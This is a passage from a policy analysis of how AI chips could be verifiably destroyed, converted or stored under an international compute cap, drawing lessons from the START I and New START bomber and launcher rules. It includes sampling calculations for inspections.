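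American export rules have already shown this. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that were fast and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all of their speed for AI work but whose links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US government dropped the limit on link speed and tightened the limit on processing performance. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing performance but 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which suited it well to running models.

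Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting a group of chips by speed or by memory, whichever gives the higher figure. If only speed counted, an owner could have 106 H20s without crossing the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but the fourteenth H20 crosses it by memory. A removal rule also needs to account for more than speed. If slowing the processor were enough to take a chip out of the count, owners would have a reason to do this to chips that rely mostly on their memory and links.

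An AI chip can also do more over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Sytsma's 2026 RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly finds that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once a leading developer has demonstrated it. Whereas a restored Trident tube would only ever have held one missile, a few hundred secretly restored AI chips would become more useful every year.

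A compute cap would also cover many more items than the nuclear treaties did. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Removal rules can apply only to chips that someone has declared or found.

### Five options

In the nuclear treaties' terms, destroying or permanently disabling a chip is elimination, and limiting it or moving it to other work is conversion. A chip in sealed storage is more like a non-deployed launcher. The judgements in the table are rough because nobody has published measurements of what most of these options would cost to reverse.

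| Option | What use survives | What an inspector could see | Likely reversal cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | None | Broken silicon | The price of a new chip, about $31,000 in 2025 | Available now |
| Permanent electrical disabling | None | An intact chip that does not start | High if the design is good | Needs new hardware |
| Firmware or licence limits | Anything below the limit | Very little without trusting the chip's own report | Low per chip once someone has defeated the limit | Needs research to withstand a government |
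| Clusters that can only run models | Running models and some other computing | Cables, switches and camera footage | Very low | Under two years, by one estimate |
| Sealed storage | None while sealed, everything afterwards | Seals, serial numbers and a lack of power | Very low | Available now |

### Physical destruction

An AI chip is a package of one or more processors and several stacks of memory, mounted on a circuit board inside a server. Taking the server apart leaves every chip working, so eliminating a chip requires damaging the silicon itself. START I followed the same principle when it required crews to cut a bomber's fuselage somewhere other than at an assembly joint.

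Nobody can realistically repair a crushed or shredded processor, but its owner can buy another. Destroying chips therefore keeps a party under a cap only if the cap also covers new chips. Scher and colleagues would allow limits on annual production, to prevent a party from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing from the agreement.

The draft agreement treats a broken, surplus or retired chip as a working one until the agreement's technical body has arranged for its destruction to be certified. Parties could not destroy chips without oversight, and they would need permission to salvage or resell any components. Chips fail often in large data centres, so an owner that could remove them from the count on its own word might falsely report thousands of failures and move the chips elsewhere. START I's accident rule, which relied on the owner's word, would therefore not work for chips.

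The draft leaves the methods of destruction to an annex that is not yet written. It has no equivalent of START I's eight-metre hole or 0.78-metre cut. This is a serious gap, because the technical body would have to agree on a standard before anyone could certify that a chip had been destroyed.

A standard for erasing data could provide a starting point. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* sets three grades:

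- Clearing protects data against simple attempts to recover it, for example by overwriting a disk.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a well-equipped laboratory, but the disk may still be usable.
- Destroying does the same and also leaves the disk unable to store data again.

The guidelines also include a sample certificate with spaces for the serial number, the method and the name of the person who checked the result. Unlike New START, they have a scale for the effort someone would need to undo the work, which is close to the idea of a reversal cost.

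But the guidelines protect information, while a compute cap limits capacity. A purged disk works as well as it did before, so the first two grades would not take any chips out of a cap. Only the third is relevant, and it may be stricter than necessary in some respects, because a small fragment of a disk can still hold readable data, whereas a processor is useless once broken in two. A chip standard would instead have to ensure that the crew breaks every processor in the package (some newer designs have two) and the memory stacks, which someone might reuse.

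### Permanent electrical disabling

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone tried to open it, the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could also use a strong current to burn out many microscopic fuses inside the chip, permanently disabling it.

This mechanism is meant as a defence, but an owner could presumably use it to retire a chip. It deliberately has no remote trigger, so the owner would have to activate it on site, where inspectors could watch.

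Confirming that a chip has been permanently disabled would be difficult. A disabled chip looks the same as a working one, and a chip that fails to start may only have been switched off by its firmware. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know which circuits the fuses cut and whether any other route remained, much as Russian inspectors would have needed to understand the B-52H's wiring.

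If the fuses cut enough separate circuits, a repair would probably cost more than a new chip. But crushing the chip gives stronger evidence for less effort, so an owner would have little reason to rely on fuses alone.

Existing chips also lack the mechanism. Ansari rates built-in off-switches as needing research and development, and quotes a designer's warning that new AI chips take years to build and longer to replace old ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that current tamper protection may be too weak for high-stakes international use, and that large stockpiles of unprotected chips could be used to get around the rules.

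### Firmware and licence limits

Firmware, the low-level software that controls how a chip runs, could hold the chip below a set speed, limit how many other chips it exchanges data with, or block certain workloads. Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body restrict the precision of the numbers a chip works with, because AI models need much less precision than most scientific computing. The owner could still use the chip for anything within the limits.

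A chip can also be made to depend on a licence that expires. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. Petrie and colleagues propose a "guarantee processor", a second chip that controls everything going in and out of the AI chip. It could stop the AI chip from working unless the owner installed an approved update, for example every three months.

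An expiring licence has a clear advantage over New START's conversions because a group of governments, instead of the chip's owner, could control whether the limit is lifted. The Navy could undo a launch tube's conversion on its own, but an unlicensed chip stays limited until whoever controls the licences issues a new one.

Even at 1% of their normal processing speed, 100,000 H100s with expired licences would together match 1,000 fully working ones, more than 60 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. A cap would have to keep counting the remaining capacity or require a lower fallback speed.

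Inspectors could not check such a limit by eye, so the chip would have to send a signed report of its settings, and the inspectors would have to trust the circuit that signed it.

The main weakness of a software limit is that someone who defeats it once can often defeat it on every similar chip. For example, to leave more graphics cards for gamers, Nvidia designed the RTX 3060, released in February 2021, to detect a common type of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halve its speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver software that lifted the limit in some setups. By May 2022, outside developers had released mining software that overcame the limit completely, and owners could download it.

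This precedent offers some encouragement, because the limit slowed miners for over a year even though Nvidia had designed it for a consumer product without tamper-proof enclosures or inspectors. But the people who defeated it had far fewer resources than a government has.

The Navy would have to pay to reopen each of its 56 converted launch tubes, whereas most of the cost of defeating a chip limit comes at the start. If a government spent a hypothetical $100 million to restore 100,000 chips, it would pay $1,000 per chip, about 3% of the 2025 price of a new H100. The reversal cost for chips should therefore be stated for the whole stock, not for a single chip.

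Ansari also expects many states to find licensing unacceptable, because whoever can withhold licences can shut down another country's AI industry. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip is disabled would spread that power, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

None of this is ready for use between rival states. Ansari cites an estimate that the mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still describes enforcement hardware as largely confined to policy proposals.

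### Clusters that can only run models

Another way to convert chips is to change the network around them without altering the chips themselves. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and its inputs and outputs are mostly text.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. The chips in a pod would have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The calculation behind this uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters:

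1. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes.
2. In ordinary training, a pod sends and receives a set every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
3. A pod that only runs the model handles about 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as running the model. The gap is narrower in practice because researchers have found ways to train with slower links. Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined cheat could exchange corrections 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would make even this training about 100 times slower.

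Under that limit, loading the model into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposed solution is a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Inspectors could check the cables and the position of the switch, and cameras could watch them between visits. Inspectors would not need to see the owner's models or data. They would have to make sure nobody had hidden a radio link in a pod, which might mean enclosing each pod in a metal screen. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years. Ansari agrees that limits on outside equipment are a near-term option but considers limits built into the chips speculative.

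Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that a government could very easily reverse the arrangement. The chips remain intact and powered, in a building designed for them, and only the network equipment has to change. The arrangement is therefore the closest match to the Trident conversions, except that inspectors could see what had changed.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions of the idea, a fixed pod and an adjustable cap on how many chips may link up. Both work only if large-scale training continues to need fast links. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out how regulators could impose such limits and warns that advances in distributed training may quickly make them less effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet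 connections. Those models are about 40 times smaller than the one in the example, so they weaken the case for pods but don't refute it.

A harder objection is that pods could do most of the work of training without breaking the limit, if developers spend most of their computing power having models generate text and then train on the best of it. Running a model could also be dangerous in itself. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a cap agreed now might have to restrict running them too.

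Moving chips to other kinds of computing, such as climate simulation, is also hard to prove. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Software that classifies workloads has reached 95% accuracy, but only when the owner was not trying to disguise the workload.

Other proposals would collect better evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record all of a cluster's traffic with the outside world in a way that both sides could trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sensors for power, temperature and data traffic inside tamper-evident cases, some of which inspectors would open at random. Such evidence would show how an owner is using a chip, but not that the chip can no longer do anything else. A chip converted this way should probably move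 to a separate count instead of leaving the cap, as converted bombers did under START I.

### Sealed storage

The last option is to switch chips off and lock them away under seal. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a version of this, in which the owner must power off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors or approved devices must continually confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

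The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. A seal on a container of chips would serve the same purpose as the seals on the stored American bombers in Arizona. Inspectors would first have to check the serial numbers and make sure the chips inside were real.

Reversing the measure would cost almost no money and would take only as long as breaking the seals and putting the chips back into servers. It could take much less time if the chips had stayed in their racks with the power off. Sealed storage would therefore warn the other side of a reversal but barely delay it, so the other side would have to be able to respond quickly. The tamper response that Petrie and colleagues propose could change this. A chip that destroyed itself when someone removed it without permission would be safe to store, but no such chip exists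 yet.

Storing AI chips normally amounts to eliminating them slowly, because they are useful for only a few years before newer ones replace them. This might not happen under a strict agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would also restrict research on faster chips. Stored chips would then keep much of their value.

For these reasons, stored chips should still count toward a cap, just as empty launchers counted toward New START's limit of 800. A separate, lower limit could then apply to chips in use.

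### What the proposals prefer

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight published proposals for AI agreements. Their table of ways to control declared chips shows that most proposals rely on supervision:

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Limits on links between chips | 5 |
| Remote off-switches | 4 |
| Licences enforced by firmware | 3 |
| Limits on speed or precision | 2 |
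| Gathering chips into monitored facilities | 1 |

The comparison has no category for certified destruction, although Scher and colleagues have a rule for it. Researchers have written mostly about keeping chips under control and much less about how chips could leave it.

Scher and colleagues would not destroy the existing stock of AI chips, because the world would lose the benefits of running today's models and they believe governments can track chips well enough to make destruction unnecessary. They note that destruction would lengthen the time a government needed to build a superintelligence after breaking the agreement. If the factories were destroyed too, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to intervene.

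Koopmanschap and Barten share that confidence in tracking for declared facilities, but they expect the search for hidden ones to become intractable as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably detect facilities of more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. If a party can hide a few thousand chips, any chip removed from the count without being destroyed could be added to the hidden stock. That is a good reason to destroy retired chips, even under an agreement that lets owners keep using the rest. Destroying them would also cost owners relatively little, because they would mostly retire their oldest chips.

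Scher and colleagues think chips still in use must either be gathered in monitored facilities or all be destroyed. The web version of their draft, *Article V Chip Consolidation*, published on the site of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that gathering the chips would make them easier to destroy if a party kept violating the agreement. It estimates that reliable controls built into the chips are two to five years away.

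## A procedure for certifying that AI hardware has been removed

Nobody has published a complete procedure for removing AI chips from the total counted under a compute cap. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a certificate for every destroyed chip but leaves the methods to an annex. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "verified decommissioning" for chips whose owners declare them broken or obsolete, so that nobody can secretly resell them, but does not set out the steps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors could pick a random sample of chips by serial number and check them for tampering.

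The nine steps below combine these pieces with rules from START I and New START to form a new procedure. The last column of the table gives the sources for parts taken from published proposals for AI chips.

| Step | What happens | Published proposal for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare | The owner lists every chip by serial number | Scher and colleagues |
| 2. Choose | The owner picks destruction or conversion for each batch | None known |
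| 3. Agree | Both sides settle the method, and what would count as failure, before work starts | Scher and colleagues, for approval of destruction methods |
| 4. Exhibit | The owner shows the first finished item, and the other side tests it | None known |
| 5. Notify | The owner sends dates and serial numbers for each batch | Scher and colleagues, for transfers of chips |
| 6. Inspect | Inspectors check a random sample | *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, for tampering |
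| 7. Remove from the count | The count goes down at one named act | Scher and colleagues, for destruction |
| 8. Recheck | Inspectors return to converted chips | None known for converted chips |
| 9. Settle disputes | A disputed chip has a fixed status until a deadline | None known |

### Declaring each chip

The procedure has to start with a list of the chips, because an undeclared chip, like the undeclared Russian mobile launchers under START I, is never submitted for destruction or conversion.

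START I required each missile built for mobile launchers to have a unique production number, which the owner applied with its own technology, according to the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. The State Department's *Notification Protocol* required the owner to report any change in its declared forces within five days.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to submit a register of its chips with their location, type and serial numbers. Each party would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. START I's five-day rule would be a useful addition for chips that break or go missing between updates.

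A party could declare data centres instead of chips, but Scher and Thiergart point out that more than 80% of data-centre electricity is used for purposes other than AI. Inspectors would then visit many buildings that contain no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The group allegedly shipped the real servers away and then filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies (Fortune, 2026). Cameras allegedly filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later passed an audit by the US Commerce Department. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that one defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from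 the facility's law firm during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using printed numbers only as a first screen. To confirm that a chip is real, inspectors would switch it on and send it a challenge that it can answer only with a secret key built into it. Neither a dummy server nor a dead chip could answer, so the owner would have to account for dead chips in some other way.

The register should also specify who is responsible for a missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would assign responsibility to the last recorded holder. Under a cap, the missing chip could stay in that holder's count, which is the opposite of START I's accident rule.

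### Agreeing the method before work starts

Both treaties let the owner choose between elimination and conversion, and there is no strong reason to take that choice away. Under New START, however, a cheap, reversible conversion reduced the count by as much as destruction did, which gave owners a reason to convert. Counting the two outcomes differently would fix this without prohibiting either.

New START gave the other side no veto over the conversion method, and Russia first saw a converted Trident tube after the Navy had finished it. By then, switching to a better method would have meant redoing every converted tube.

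For chips, the two sides should therefore approve each method before the owner uses it. They should also write down what would count as failure, which neither treaty did for conversions. A batch of chips could fail for any of four reasons:

- A chip starts when it should be dead, or runs faster than its agreed limit.
- A processor or memory stack is still whole after the crew has crushed the chip.
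- A serial number on the list belongs to a dummy, or to no chip at all.
- The owner refuses to let inspectors test a chip that they have picked.

The last reason would have covered Russia's best argument in the Trident dispute, which was about access to the converted tubes. The other reasons are modelled on START I's eight-metre hole, which an outsider could measure without knowing how a silo works.

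### Testing the first item

Under New START, inspectors saw the first converted item of each type but had no power to reject it. Chips can be tested much more rigorously. A country could give its rival 100 converted chips to take apart, worth about $3.1 million at 2025 prices, whereas no navy would do this with a submarine. The rival's engineers would then have an agreed period, say 90 days, to try to restore them. The time and money they needed would show both governments how hard the conversion is to reverse. The United States and Russia argued for years over converted American bombers and submarine tubes because they had no such measurement.

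The owner would have good reason to hesitate, because the engineers might learn how the chip works, and a method for defeating the limit on 100 chips would probably defeat it on the rest. A jointly run laboratory might help with the first problem. Ansari cites a framework for AI auditing whose highest level includes destructive tests on hardware samples, but the framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

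Once a method has passed, the owner can follow the START pattern and give notice 30 days before work on a batch, then again within five days of its start and finish. Each notice would list the serial numbers. The owner should also announce any later change to the converted chips, as the United States promised to do for the covers on its B-1 bombers.

### How many of 100,000 chips to inspect

Suppose a country has converted 100,000 H100 chips, and inspectors want to know whether it left some of them unconverted. If a share *p* of the chips is bad, a chip picked at random is good with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* chips picked at random are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

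n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of the chips are bad, *n* is 299. If 0.1% are bad, it is 2,995.

The smallest share that inspectors need to detect depends on what a country could do with the chips they miss. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training run their draft would allow, in about two years. More chips would take proportionally less time.

| Bad chips among 100,000 | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance | Time the bad chips would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
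|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 12 days |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 16 (0.016%) | 18,722 | 2 years |

The formula slightly overstates how many chips inspectors must check because it allows for picking the same chip twice. If they never do, the three sample sizes fall to 298, about 2,950 and about 17,100.

At ten minutes per check, ten inspectors working in pairs could inspect a sample of 299 in about ten hours, within the 12 hours that New START allowed for a visit. But even if every check passed, several hundred working chips could remain, enough for a prohibited training run in a few weeks. The larger sample would take the same team about 100 hours, which is probably worth it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that random audits would probably be enough because frontier training needs so many chips. That is reasonable for the first row of the table, but the argument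 weakens as training requires fewer chips.

These sample sizes assume that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If the test misses half of them, the sample needed to detect a 1% share of bad chips rises from 299 to 598. If inspectors check only the stickers, and someone has moved those stickers to other chips, no sample size will reveal the swap.

Larger samples also catch more honest mistakes. Suppose a careful crew accidentally leaves one chip in 10,000 unconverted. A sample of 299 would include at least one such chip about 3% of the time, and a sample of 2,995 about 26% of the time. One bad chip should therefore lead to a second, larger sample, not an accusation. The two sides would have to agree on that rule in advance, since neither would accept it in the middle of a dispute.

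The inspectors should choose the serial numbers themselves, after the owner has finished and at short notice. Otherwise the owner could prepare just the chips that will be checked.

When chips are to be destroyed, inspectors would instead test the sample first and then watch a crew crush the whole batch, because nobody can tell whether a crushed chip was a working H100 or a dummy. START I's early inspection of cruise-missile bombers followed the same order.

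### The act that takes a chip out of the count

START I specified the precise moment when each weapon left the count, whereas New START generally relied on the owner's notice of completion. New START's approach left room for the dispute over whether Russia had to accept the 56 converted tubes before they left the count.

A destroyed chip could leave the count when inspectors sign the certificate for its batch. START I let bombers leave the count earlier, but a bomber without a tail is useless and satellites can see it. A partly destroyed batch of chips can still contain working chips and isn't visible from orbit, so there is no reason to remove any of them from the count before the certificate is signed.

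START I's rule for converted bombers is a better model for converted chips than New START's. Under START I, the count did not change until the other side had inspected the bomber or 20 days had passed, so the other side could not block a conversion by declining to inspect. For chips, the time limit should run only while the owner is offering access.

### Rechecks and disputes

Inspectors need to revisit converted chips, but not crushed ones. The American conversions remained valid under New START for almost six years without inspections. A chip agreement could avoid this by letting conversion certificates lapse. For example, if an owner refused inspections for six months, its converted chips would count in full again.

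Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to recheck chips without entering a data centre. In their scheme, designed for American export controls, officials would name a chip by serial number, and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A treaty would need a neutral office instead. Checking 299 of 100,000 chips each year would be a modest burden, since it involves only 0.3% of the stock.

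This method works well for chips converted by burning out fuses, because the owner cannot reverse that change. But an owner that had lifted a firmware limit could restore it in the 24 hours before shipping the chip, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong. If the conversion limited the network around the chips, as with clusters that can only run models, testing a single chip would not show how it had been connected. For firmware and network limits, inspectors would have to visit without warning or rely on seals and cameras.

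They could also track where chips are. A chip can answer a message from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have tried this on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Measuring the delay requires the chip to be running and connected to a network, and it doesn't reveal the chip's speed.

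Some disputes would remain, and the rules would need to specify whether a chip still counts while its removal is disputed. Under New START, a deadlock favoured the owner. The draft by Scher and colleagues would favour the owner's rival, because a retired chip stays in the count until the technical body has arranged certification, and both the United States and China could veto that body's decisions. Either country could therefore keep thousands of the other's crushed chips in the count indefinitely.

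A narrower rule would be fairer to both sides. The objecting party would have to name one of the agreed reasons for failure and give the serial numbers of the chips concerned. Those chips would stay in the count for, say, 90 days while a joint team tested them. They would be removed from the count if the objector did not take part in the test, and would stay in it if the owner did not.

### Two ways to count a converted chip

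The simplest rule is that a converted chip no longer counts toward any limit, as with converted bombers and tubes under New START. The alternative is an intermediate class modelled on New START's non-deployed launchers, which counted toward the limit of 800 but not the limit of 700. A converted chip would then count toward a higher limit on all chips but not toward the limit on chips in use.

The difference grows over time because owners replace chips so often. A country at a cap of 700,000 working chips could buy 100,000 new chips every year and convert the same number of old ones. If converted chips count as zero, it would have 500,000 of them after five years. Restoring them all would raise its total from 700,000 working chips to 1.2 million, an increase of 71%. Its computing power would increase by less, since the restored chips would be the oldest.

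Adding a total limit of 800,000 chips would let the country hold only 100,000 converted chips, so from the second year it would have to destroy one old chip for every one it converted. Restoring the converted chips would add at most 14%.

The cost of restoring a chip would decide whether it belongs in the intermediate class. A reasonable rule is to count a chip as zero only if restoring it would cost at least as much as buying a replacement. A crushed chip would meet this threshold, but a chip with a firmware limit that a government could lift for $1,000 would not. The list price is a minimum for the threshold, because a country that wanted to cheat would need a chip that appears on no register and would presumably pay extra for it. If the owner can restore a chip faster than inspectors can return, it belongs in the intermediate class whatever the cost.

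Such a class would have made much of Russia's complaint irrelevant. If converted tubes and bombers had counted toward a total limit of about 900, it would not have mattered whether the United States could restore them. But negotiators would have had to set the limit that high from the start. Under the actual limit of 800, counting them would have forced the United States to give up about 100 other launchers and bombers, and it is unlikely to have agreed to that.

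A converted chip also becomes more useful as AI gets cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a steeper example. In January 2025, one model answered PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each, and less than 18 months later another did equally well for 0.04 cents each.

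At a rate of 13-fold a year, a chip limited to 1% of its speed could, in about 22 months, run a model as good as one that needs the whole chip today. It would probably take longer, because part of the price fall comes from newer hardware, which doesn't help an old chip. For training, where Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement, the same change would take about four years. A limit that looks strict when the parties sign may no longer look strict at the first review. The parties could tighten the limit every year, or require the owner to destroy each converted chip by a fixed date.

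### How chips differ from bombers and launch tubes

The treaty rules were written for a few hundred large objects that satellites could monitor, whereas AI chips look alike and are small enough to carry. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of an H100, that sum would buy about 97,000 chips, nearly as many as in the worked example.

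Because chips are interchangeable, an owner could also cheat by putting a good chip's serial number on a dead one, presenting the dead one for destruction and keeping the good one. This kind of swap was not possible with a Trident submarine. The secret key inside each chip offers some protection, but only if the chip still works well enough to respond to a query.

The sample needed to detect a given percentage of bad chips barely grows with the total. To detect a 1% violation, inspectors need to sample about 299 chips whether the total is 100,000 or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, and detecting a violation of 100 chips in a million would take a sample of about 29,500.

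Frequent failures create a more awkward problem. Published failure rates differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year.
- IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of these cases needed repair by the vendor.
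- Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which gives this figure, also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

For 100,000 chips, the first rate means about 450 replacements a year, while a failure every 30 minutes means about 17,500 incidents a year. Most incidents do not destroy a chip, since an interrupted job can often restart, but the gap between the two figures leaves a dishonest owner plenty of room to overstate its losses. If the owner wrote off 1,000 H100s a year when only 450 had died, the other side could not call the figure implausible, and the 550 extra chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks.

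New START's rule on items damaged beyond repair, which included items that cost too much to repair, would therefore be dangerous for chips. Dead chips should stay in the count, in sealed containers, until inspectors watch them being crushed with the next batch. An owner at its limit could not install replacements until then, so it would have a reason to hurry. The crew would have to break the memory too. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found that memory on the chips in one large system was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the hardware, so a failed chip may well contain reusable memory.

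But AI chips become obsolete faster than bombers, unless an agreement also stops the development of better chips. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52 into the 2050s, so reversing a B-52's conversion would remain militarily useful for decades. Inspectors would have to watch each converted chip for only a few years, and its owner would lose little by destroying it at the end.

The procedure also does not cover undeclared chips. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on declared sites, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A certificate for 100,000 crushed chips would be accurate but misleading if another 10,000 were running in a hidden room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using inspections and infrared satellite images to look for such places, a separate task from certification.

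### Whether only destruction should count

These differences make a good case for a stricter rule, under which a chip leaves the count only when it is destroyed. Inspectors would need to verify each chip's destruction only once, and the chip would stay destroyed after inspections ended. Neither new firmware nor more efficient AI could make a crushed chip usable again. The two sides would also avoid disputes over a term as vague as "incapable".

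The usual objection to destroying AI hardware is that owners will refuse because it is so expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each in November 2026, and 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues note that in the United States the government must compensate owners when it takes private property for public purposes. START I offers some support for the objection, since the United States left 100 empty silos in place partly because of the cost of destroying them.

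The price is more manageable than it sounds. Epoch AI reports that the AI company Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Owners would also retire their oldest chips first. If chips lose value evenly over five years, 100,000 four-year-old H100s would be worth about $620 million.

A rule that only destruction removes a chip from the count would not force anyone to destroy chips. An owner could keep its old chips and let them count, as the United States did with its silos. The rule would become expensive if the cap were well below what the parties already own, because they would have to scrap new chips along with old ones. The intermediate class would be most useful in that case, because an owner could convert its newer chips, keep some value from them and destroy them later. Only destruction would remove a chip from the count completely.
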